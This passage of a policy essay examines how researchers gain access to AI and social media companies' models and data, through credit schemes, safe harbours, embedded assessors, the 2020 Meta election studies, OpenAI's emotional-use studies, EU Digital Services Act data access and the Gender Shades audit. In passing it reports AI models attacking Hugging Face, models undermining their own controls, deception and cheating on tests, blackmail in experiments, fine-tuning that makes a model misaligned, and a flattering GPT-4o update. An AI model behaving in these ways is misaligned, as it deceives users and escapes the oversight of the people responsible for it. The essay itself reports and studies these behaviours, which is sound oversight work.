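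The evidence that a tie helped OpenAI hear of the risk sooner is weak. In its June announcement, the company calls the discovery "a recent study" and does not explain how it learned of it. It didn't need a special contact, because the paper had been free online since February and the press had covered it within days. Turner and Soligo's teams worked just as fast with open models. The OpenAI researchers did know Evans, whom they thank for comments on their work. But they also thank Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic, a competitor, so scientists in this small field evidently exchange comments whether or not one side has funded the other.

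OpenAI understood the result quickly mainly because it already had researchers who studied the internals of models, and because it could read GPT-4o's activations. Cohen and Levinthal call this absorptive capacity, and OpenAI had built it with its own research budget. The credits made it easier for curious outsiders to experiment on OpenAI's model instead of someone else's, so the company received a free and thorough investigation of its own product. This is a better reason to give out credits than the hope of hearing about findings early.

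OpenAI acted partly on what it learned. It tested a remedy, released data and code, and advised developers to check the examples they use near the end of training. But it said only that its methods could become an early-warning system, and it named no product or training process that had changed. Anthropic went further in response to the blackmail experiments, altering the safety training of later models.

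### What different kinds of access allow

Betley's team could find the effect through a fine-tuning service but could not see its cause in GPT-4o. OpenAI needed the model's activations to do that. Many disputes about research access are about differences like this one, between being able to fine-tune a model and being able to examine its activations.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Example of a question it can answer |
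|---|---|---|
| Chat | Use the product as a customer does | Does the chatbot give bad advice to someone in distress? |
| Programming interface | Send thousands of prompts automatically and vary the instructions | How often does it do so, and for which kinds of user? |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on chosen examples | Does training on one subject change behaviour on others? |
| Internal activations | Read and alter the model's computations | What inside the model causes the behaviour? |
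| Weights | Do all of the above, and keep a permanent copy | Can an attacker remove the safeguards, and can others repeat the experiment? |

Weights are the internal numbers that make up a model. A university that has a model's weights needs nobody's permission to study it, as the Bonn study shows, but it needs its own computers and can study only models whose developers have released the weights. These models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Fine-tuning through a company's service is a useful compromise, because it lets academics change a leading model without having its weights. None of these levels of access shows how customers use a product, which requires user data.

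Greater access also increases the risk of misuse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out that someone could use a fine-tuning service to make a model malicious on purpose, with training examples that look innocent enough to pass the company's checks. They could do this by following the published method on the same service that made the discovery possible, so a company has a legitimate reason to check who is using its service and for what purpose.

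### Credits and free accounts

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which supported Betley's team, offers qualifying projects credits for the company's API, as R&D World notes. Anthropic has a similar scheme for Claude. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning open-weight models. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 2026) expanded a much larger scheme that gives academics free ChatGPT accounts.

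| Scheme | Value | Who can apply | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, as of 2025 | Researchers with a suitable project | Responsible use of AI and its risks, within OpenAI's usage policies |
| Anthropic's external researcher scheme | Credits for Claude | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Topics that Anthropic considers important |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | Anyone with a suitable safety project | Safety research on open-weight models |
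| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | ChatGPT Plus for the recipient and up to two collaborators | Eligible academics in any field | Research in general |

At 2025 prices, $1,000 would have paid for about 22 training runs like the one that produced emergent misalignment, not counting the cost of testing. That is enough for a doctoral student to follow up an odd result, but not for a large study. A company can hand out many grants this small without looking closely at each one, which is an advantage because nobody would have thought to propose emergent misalignment in a detailed application.

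Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, offers up to 50 times as much. It lists emergent misalignment among the topics it wants researchers to study, and asks whether the effect requires deliberately harmful examples or could arise by accident when a customer fine-tunes a model. It also suggests work on safeguards that survive further training and on ways to filter dangerous material out of training data. The company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so answers to these questions would help show whether its own strategy is safe, and would also help others who release or use open models. The company says its list is incomplete, so researchers have some freedom to propose their own questions.

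The free ChatGPT accounts are general help for science, and companies should not count them as support for AI risk research. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). It began in July 2026 and was immediately oversubscribed. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) records more than 13,000 applications, requesting up to 65,000 places, for a first group of 10,000. OpenAI chose that group by lottery. In November, it raised the programme's target from 100,000 researchers to 200,000 and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served.

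A chemist or a historian may find such an account very useful, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. But someone who wants to study the risks of ChatGPT mostly gets the kind of access any paying customer has. They could use it to see how the chatbot responds to a few difficult messages or to help write code for a larger experiment, but not to repeat Betley's study.

### Retired models and forbidden tests

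Researchers who depend on a company's model can lose it at short notice. In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, an early model for writing code, that it would shut the model down in three days. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about 100 papers had relied on Codex and that nobody would be able to repeat their experiments. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers keep using Codex through the Researcher Access Program.

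That was a sensible fix, but it depended on the company's goodwill. Companies now replace their models every few months, while a paper can take a year to pass peer review. By the time a critic tries to check a result found only in one closed model, the company may have withdrawn that version, along with any fine-tuned copies. Emergent misalignment has avoided this problem because other teams reproduced it in models they could download and keep.

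Terms of use can also hinder safety research, because companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate harmful material, which safety researchers often have to do. In late 2023, for example, Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account more than once while he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films. A researcher in this position loses access and has to worry about being sued.

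In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith and report faults responsibly. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because companies can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals posing as researchers, the proposal would let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for people in advance, or have an independent reviewer examine suspensions afterwards. More than 100 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

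After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. This was a real concession, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. Other companies mostly protected people who looked for conventional security holes, such as ways to steal data. Those protections might not cover someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, which is a serious fault but not necessarily a security hole.

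A safe harbour costs a company almost nothing compared with a grant programme, and it helps researchers who would never accept the company's money. The main argument against it is that people might pose as researchers to find ways to misuse a model. University review would reduce that danger but would exclude independent researchers, who have found many faults, unless another body vouched for them.

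The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns part of this idea into a commitment. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories promise that once such a model is on the market, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought (the written reasoning that comes before an answer). Some models are exempt, for example if the company can show that a similar model is already known to be safe.

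Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their findings. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's procedure for reporting faults. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, much like publication review in a sponsored research agreement.

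OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. The code is stronger than a company's own promise because the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. But the company sets the criteria for which evaluators qualify, and the access is meant for assessing large-scale dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, so a psychologist who wants to study chatbots and loneliness may not qualify. The code also does not guarantee fine-tuning access, which Betley's team needed.

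### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Even generous access to a finished model can't show how a company behaves while building one. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the nonprofit Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose earlier in development than outsiders usually begin testing.

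OpenAI has since given some outside organisations access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four: Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies their behaviour; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. None is a university. Teams must work in OpenAI's offices for weeks or months and meet its security requirements, which few academics with students and lectures could manage. Universities would probably need to second staff to one of these organisations to take part.

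The terms differ between the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on related questions before, so OpenAI already knew Apollo's methods. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

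Goodfire's arrangement is closer to a service for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Of the four arrangements, this may be the best for passing knowledge to the company quickly and the worst for informing the public about whether the company is doing a good job.

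Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of the pilot unusually clearly. Transluce staff will have six weeks, from early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They will see a few models' raw chains of thought, many records of earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and office space. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for further access.

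Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can state which requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. These terms resemble publication review in a sponsored research agreement, with the useful addition that the researchers can tell readers where information is missing.

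Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics object mainly that this is much less than OpenAI had promised. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.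 She said employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to withdraw it quietly. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

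The restriction on informal conversation is a serious weakness if the aim is to find unknown risks. An engineer who has noticed something odd is more likely to mention it over lunch than in a meeting that OpenAI has arranged, and less likely to mention it at all if the company will learn who said it. Some of the other limits are easier to defend. Model weights and training methods are valuable to thieves and competitors, and a company could reasonably run a small trial before giving outsiders free access to its building.

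OpenAI should learn much from the assessors even on these terms, because they will study its latest models using its own records and report to it before anyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors call for time to fix problems before publication. Betley and colleagues had far less information and no access to unreleased models, but they could choose any question and publish the answer without showing it to OpenAI first.

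## Company data in studies of Facebook's feed and ChatGPT's users

Researchers with access to a model can test how it answers a lonely teenager, but they need records of real use to learn how many lonely teenagers talk to it every night and whether those teenagers see less of their friends after three months. Only the company has complete records, which helps explain why research on AI systems already in use is scarce.

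Rare harms are especially hard for outsiders to study. If one user in a thousand became seriously dependent on a chatbot, a university that recruited 1,000 users at random would expect to find one such person, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so at that rate about 400,000 of its users would be dependent, and its developer could look for what they had in common.

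Other risks depend on how people and a system react to each other. Social media companies use feed-ranking algorithms to choose which posts each person sees first, partly by predicting what that person will click on. The posts people see affect what they click on, which in turn affects the posts they see next. A researcher with the code would still need the click data to know what people saw.

Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful with these records. EU privacy law restricts the sharing of personal data, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Deleting names often doesn't help, because someone who describes their job, town and divorce may be easy to identify. The records can also reveal trade secrets, such as which features keep people on the service. But companies may apply these reasons selectively. Platforms that call their data too sensitive for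 researchers also sell it to customers, as Bruns (2026) points out in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

Companies that share data voluntarily can also stop. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers when studying topics from children's wellbeing to national security (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

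### Social Science One's faulty data

In the best-known abuse of Facebook data, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect information on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook needed a safer way to work with academics. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One that spring to provide one. Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the papers, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects.

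In February 2020, after long delays over privacy, Facebook released figures on about 38 million web links that people had shared. Researchers could see roughly how many people of each age group and country had viewed or clicked on a link, and in the United States they could also compare users by political leaning. To protect individuals, Facebook used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. The standard form guarantees that adding or removing one person's records changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the company chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so someone who saw the published figures would learn very little about whether a particular person was in the data. Facebook used a variant that protects single actions, such as one click.

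The noise roughly averages out over many links, so researchers can still study broad patterns. But they can't inspect the original records, and an unusual figure might be noise or a mistake.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the data with a report that Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content, and found that the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer, and apologised for what it called a technical error. The remaining users were more political than US users as a whole, which seriously biased data that people used to study polarisation. Researchers had worked with the data for more than a year, and Giglietto could find the fault only because Facebook had published a second set of figures for another purpose.

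### The rules of the 2020 election study

King and Persily also helped start a more ambitious project, in which Meta (then called Facebook) and outside academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US presidential election. The project concerned feed-ranking algorithms, not chatbots. It is still the best-documented partnership of its kind, because the participants let an independent observer watch. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and internal documents. He described what he saw to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix 2023).

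King and Persily recommended to Meta two political communication researchers, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker assembled a team of 17 academics, which later grew. They drew on people already connected with Social Science One, and Wagner noted that Meta had arguably vetted these people in advance.

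Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. The academics on the election team refused to do this, so Meta's staff handled all the individual users' records. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they never had the data on their own computers.

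The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. They also preregistered their plans, recording their hypotheses and methods before analysing the data. Velasco Rivera (2023) mentions more than a dozen such plans in *On-Platform Experimental Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 Election*. Preregistration prevented Meta from quietly dropping an analysis that turned out badly for it, and the academics from searching through hundreds of comparisons for a striking one.

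Before publication, Meta could object if a paper endangered users' privacy or broke the company's legal obligations, but it had no right to block a finding because it was unwelcome. Meta also decided which experiments were possible. Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta only let them compare existing options, which allowed them to measure some of the harm the feed did. Given these restrictions, the Annenberg School was too generous in calling the access "no-strings-attached".

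### Replacing the ranked feed

Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues reported one of the main experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). It tested how seeing their contacts' posts newest first affects people. The team recruited 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users. From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform had a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranked one. The team repeatedly surveyed both groups about politics.

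People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less, spending about a fifth less time on Facebook than the comparison group. They saw more political posts on both platforms, and on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The share of posts containing insults or slurs fell by almost half. So the ranked feed seemed to filter out unreliable sources while promoting uncivil posts, at least in those months.

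After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarised their views were, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. A related experiment removed reshared posts and also did not reduce polarisation. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Wagner wrote that removing them reduced political knowledge.

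With samples this large, the results are good evidence that switching an individual's feed for three months has little effect on their political attitudes, but much weaker evidence about whether ranked feeds have polarised the country. The participants had already used Facebook or Instagram for years, and their friends, politicians and newspapers kept writing posts for the ranked feed. Changing the feed for a few thousand people can't show what would happen if Meta changed it for everyone.

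### Independence by permission

Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He said the academics had "independence by permission". The University of Wisconsin-Madison circulated his conclusion that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

Wagner's best example is the order in which the papers were to be finished. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they told him they expected to find the smallest effects. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters* reports that he thought this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and weaken the case for regulation. There was also an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine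 several kinds of data. Wagner could not tell which explanation was right. The academics agreed to the order, but they knew less than Meta about what each study would probably show.

The outside researchers also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, because they couldn't ask precise questions about records they didn't know the company kept. One team asked for records of who followed whom on the platform, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another paper in the project did. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more.

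When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as part of growing evidence that Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. *Science* and some of the academics objected that he had gone beyond the findings, and Wagner agreed. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

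In September 2024, *Science* published a more damaging critique by Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of which changed the ranked feed to reduce misinformation. They calculated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about 24% while these measures were in force. Because the measures overlapped with the experiment, its comparison group had Facebook's normal feed for only part of the study, and readers could wrongly conclude that the normal algorithm was good at limiting misinformation.

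Guess and his colleagues replied that their paper had warned that the results might differ with another version of the algorithm or at another time. Meta had also announced some of the measures in 2020. The critique does not suggest that anyone falsified data. These points are fair, but a general warning is much less useful to a reader than being told that the company changed the algorithm halfway through the experiment. The change probably exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage in filtering out unreliable sources. It also makes the lack of an effect on polarisation harder to interpret, because the experiment partly compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made safer for the election.

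Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. He considers the project the best social scientists have done with this method, but concludes that governments should instead compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. This would avoid years of negotiation with companies that volunteer, but outsiders would need to be able to check the data because the companies would be assessing themselves.

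Meta does not seem to have learned of a new risk from the feed experiments. Its own researchers had already studied similar questions and correctly predicted small effects. Wagner thought they collaborated mainly for credibility, because they knew outsiders would take their research more seriously if independent academics had worked on it. The academics gained more, because they ran experiments on real feeds that they could not have run otherwise.

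### How OpenAI studied emotional use of ChatGPT

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies on whether ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing. One analysed ordinary users' conversations, and the other was a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

For the first study, OpenAI wanted to search millions of conversations for signs of emotional involvement without anyone reading them. It built 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a simple question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey". Five cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. If one of these returns a positive result, the program runs the related narrower classifiers. Otherwise,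 it skips them to save computing power. OpenAI made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. For the study, the system stored only the answers and none of the conversation text.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional attachment. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a list of heavy users, which reached about 6,000 people over three months. They compared this group with a random sample of other voice users, and 4,076 people from the two groups also answered a short survey.

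Most users treated ChatGPT as a tool and showed little emotion. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users showed more signs of dependence and were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

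Automated reading protects privacy well, but it makes errors hard to find. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and nobody outside the company could compare the labels with the conversations. As a partial check, the labels agreed reasonably well with users' survey answers about themselves. OpenAI also published the classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can test them on donated conversations. The study covered only English conversations, and the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

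### A four-week trial with 981 people

The records could show that dependent people used ChatGPT heavily, but not whether ChatGPT had made them dependent. The randomised trial, which MIT researchers described in a separate paper led by Cathy Mengying Fang, addressed part of this question. Its 981 participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or whatever conversations they liked. Questionnaires measured participants' loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their emotional dependence on ChatGPT and their problematic use of it.

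By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised a little less. Phang and colleagues found that, after accounting for time spent with ChatGPT, people who used voice had better outcomes than those who typed. OpenAI had expected voice to be the riskier feature. People who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had.

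The last finding received the most press attention and is the easiest to misread. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT for longer. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the average changes over the four weeks could have had other causes, such as the season or taking part in a study.

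The trial was also a mild test, since it covered only four weeks of light use. Participants had about 32 conversations each on average, a little over one a day, while the people OpenAI was most worried about might talk to ChatGPT for hours. With 981 participants, the trial could detect modest changes in averages but would include hardly anyone with a one-in-a-thousand problem. OpenAI could find such people in its records but could not establish from them what had caused their distress. Phang and colleagues therefore call the two methods complementary, and this is the best argument for the partnership. MIT's researchers could assign people to specially configured versions of ChatGPT and analyse all 31,857 conversations from the trial. But only OpenAI could study its ordinary users, and its employees were the joint paper's primary authors.

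### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced no change to ChatGPT when it released the studies. About a month later, on 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It admitted that its routine pre-release tests had not measured this behaviour, and that it had gone ahead even though some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released this model, which was likely to increase emotional reliance, just after finishing one of the largest studies of emotional reliance on a chatbot.

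In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding people to take a break during long sessions. In October, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said it had trained its model to respond better to these users and had added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The added test is the most important of these changes because it applies to every later release.

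The studies probably contributed to these changes, since they gave OpenAI a definition of the problem and a way to measure it in real conversations. But OpenAI mainly attributed the changes to its work with more than 170 doctors and psychologists. It was also under legal and public pressure, including a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The case gives the information argument some support because OpenAI studied a risk with outside experts and eventually acted on it, though it might have done the same without the partnership.

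### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta and OpenAI each decided whether to share data, with whom and about what. The European Union has tried to take these decisions away from companies. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data. They can apply directly to a company for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For private data, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers", and they can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or users' mental health, and what companies do about those risks.

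A researcher can apply to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its European base. The researcher's home regulator makes an initial assessment, but the regulator in the company's base country decides, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Irish regulator decides for most large platforms, and was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If it approves an application, it sends the company a formal request, and the company must provide the data within a reasonable period. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

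The regulator also decides how the researcher sees the data. The company can suggest a method, but the suggestion isn't binding under the detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Croatian regulator, HAKOM, mentions one option in *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a secure processing environment. This is a protected computer system where researchers can analyse records but not freely copy them out. It would let researchers examine individual records themselves, which the academics in the 2020 election study could not do.

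The procedure is demanding. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data to study whether hidden payments to influencers had helped some candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven requirements.

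| Requirement for a vetted researcher | Result of the TikTok request |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Failed: the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| Is independent of commercial interests | Failed: too little explanation |
| Discloses who funds the research | Met |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed: too little proof |
| Needs the data and time period requested | Failed: too little justification |
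| Studies systemic risks in the EU or efforts to reduce them | Met |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Failed: unclear what the team could publish without exposing personal data |

Most of these failures were about evidence, and better paperwork could fix some of them. The team had applied before regulators published much of their guidance. But two of its members had taken part in an official pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants will probably struggle too. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case and involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which favours large universities over small ones.

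The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that applicants also have to describe the data they need without knowing what the company collects. The act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, adds that the act never defines "data", and that companies take it to mean anonymous, ready-made statistics. A researcher who wants to read conversations may first have to dispute that interpretation.

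So far, the law has given researchers almost no access to private data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller told her audience that regulators had still not approved any requests. The Commission has enforced access to public data more strongly. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

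Even when it works, Article 40 won't replace cooperation with companies, because it gives researchers a right to data but not a right to run experiments. A team could not use it to give thousands of people a chronological feed or a different chatbot voice. Researchers have asked for records of the experiments that companies constantly run on their users, which for some questions would be a good substitute for running new ones. The law's great advantage is that the company doesn't choose the researchers or the topic, and can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a paper.

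ChatGPT now falls under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The act has no category for AI systems, but the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Google Search and Bing are the only other services in the category, so researchers can't use Article 40 to ask Anthropic for records of how people use Claude.

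PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply. Ireland's regulator will handle requests for the company's data. OpenAI must assess risks including harm to users' mental wellbeing, so a psychologist could request data to check its findings on emotional dependence. If she applied in the first week of January 2027 and the regulator took as long as it did with the TikTok request, she would have an answer in late April.

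## How companies responded to Gender Shades, an audit they did not commission

Outsiders can study a company's product by paying for it like any other customer, without asking the company or a regulator for anything. The best-known example in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is male or female. No company commissioned it, so it is a useful test of whether a company needs ties with academics to learn of a risk and act on it.

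### The audit and its authors

Joy Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she set out to measure how common such failures were. Existing test sets were of little use because most of the faces in them were light-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one test set that a US government agency released in 2015.

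For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many female legislators and with populations near either end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped these into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services from Microsoft and IBM and through Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

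| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that looked only at the last column could have thought its product worked acceptably for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru also analysed the South African photographs separately, to check whether poor pictures from some of the other parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's pictures were consistent, and its legislators varied most in skin colour. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker women.

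Buolamwini and Gebru did have ties to companies. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the audit appeared, and Microsoft was one of the companies tested. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, which has corporate members and whose web page for *Gender Shades* invites their employees to register for a members' portal. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder. Microsoft had the best results of the three companies, which could suggest favouritism, but all three were tested on the same photographs, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was still 20.8%. The case is evidence about research that companies did not request or help to design, but it can't show what researchers with no corporate ties would have achieved.

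### Notice to the companies and the 2019 follow-up

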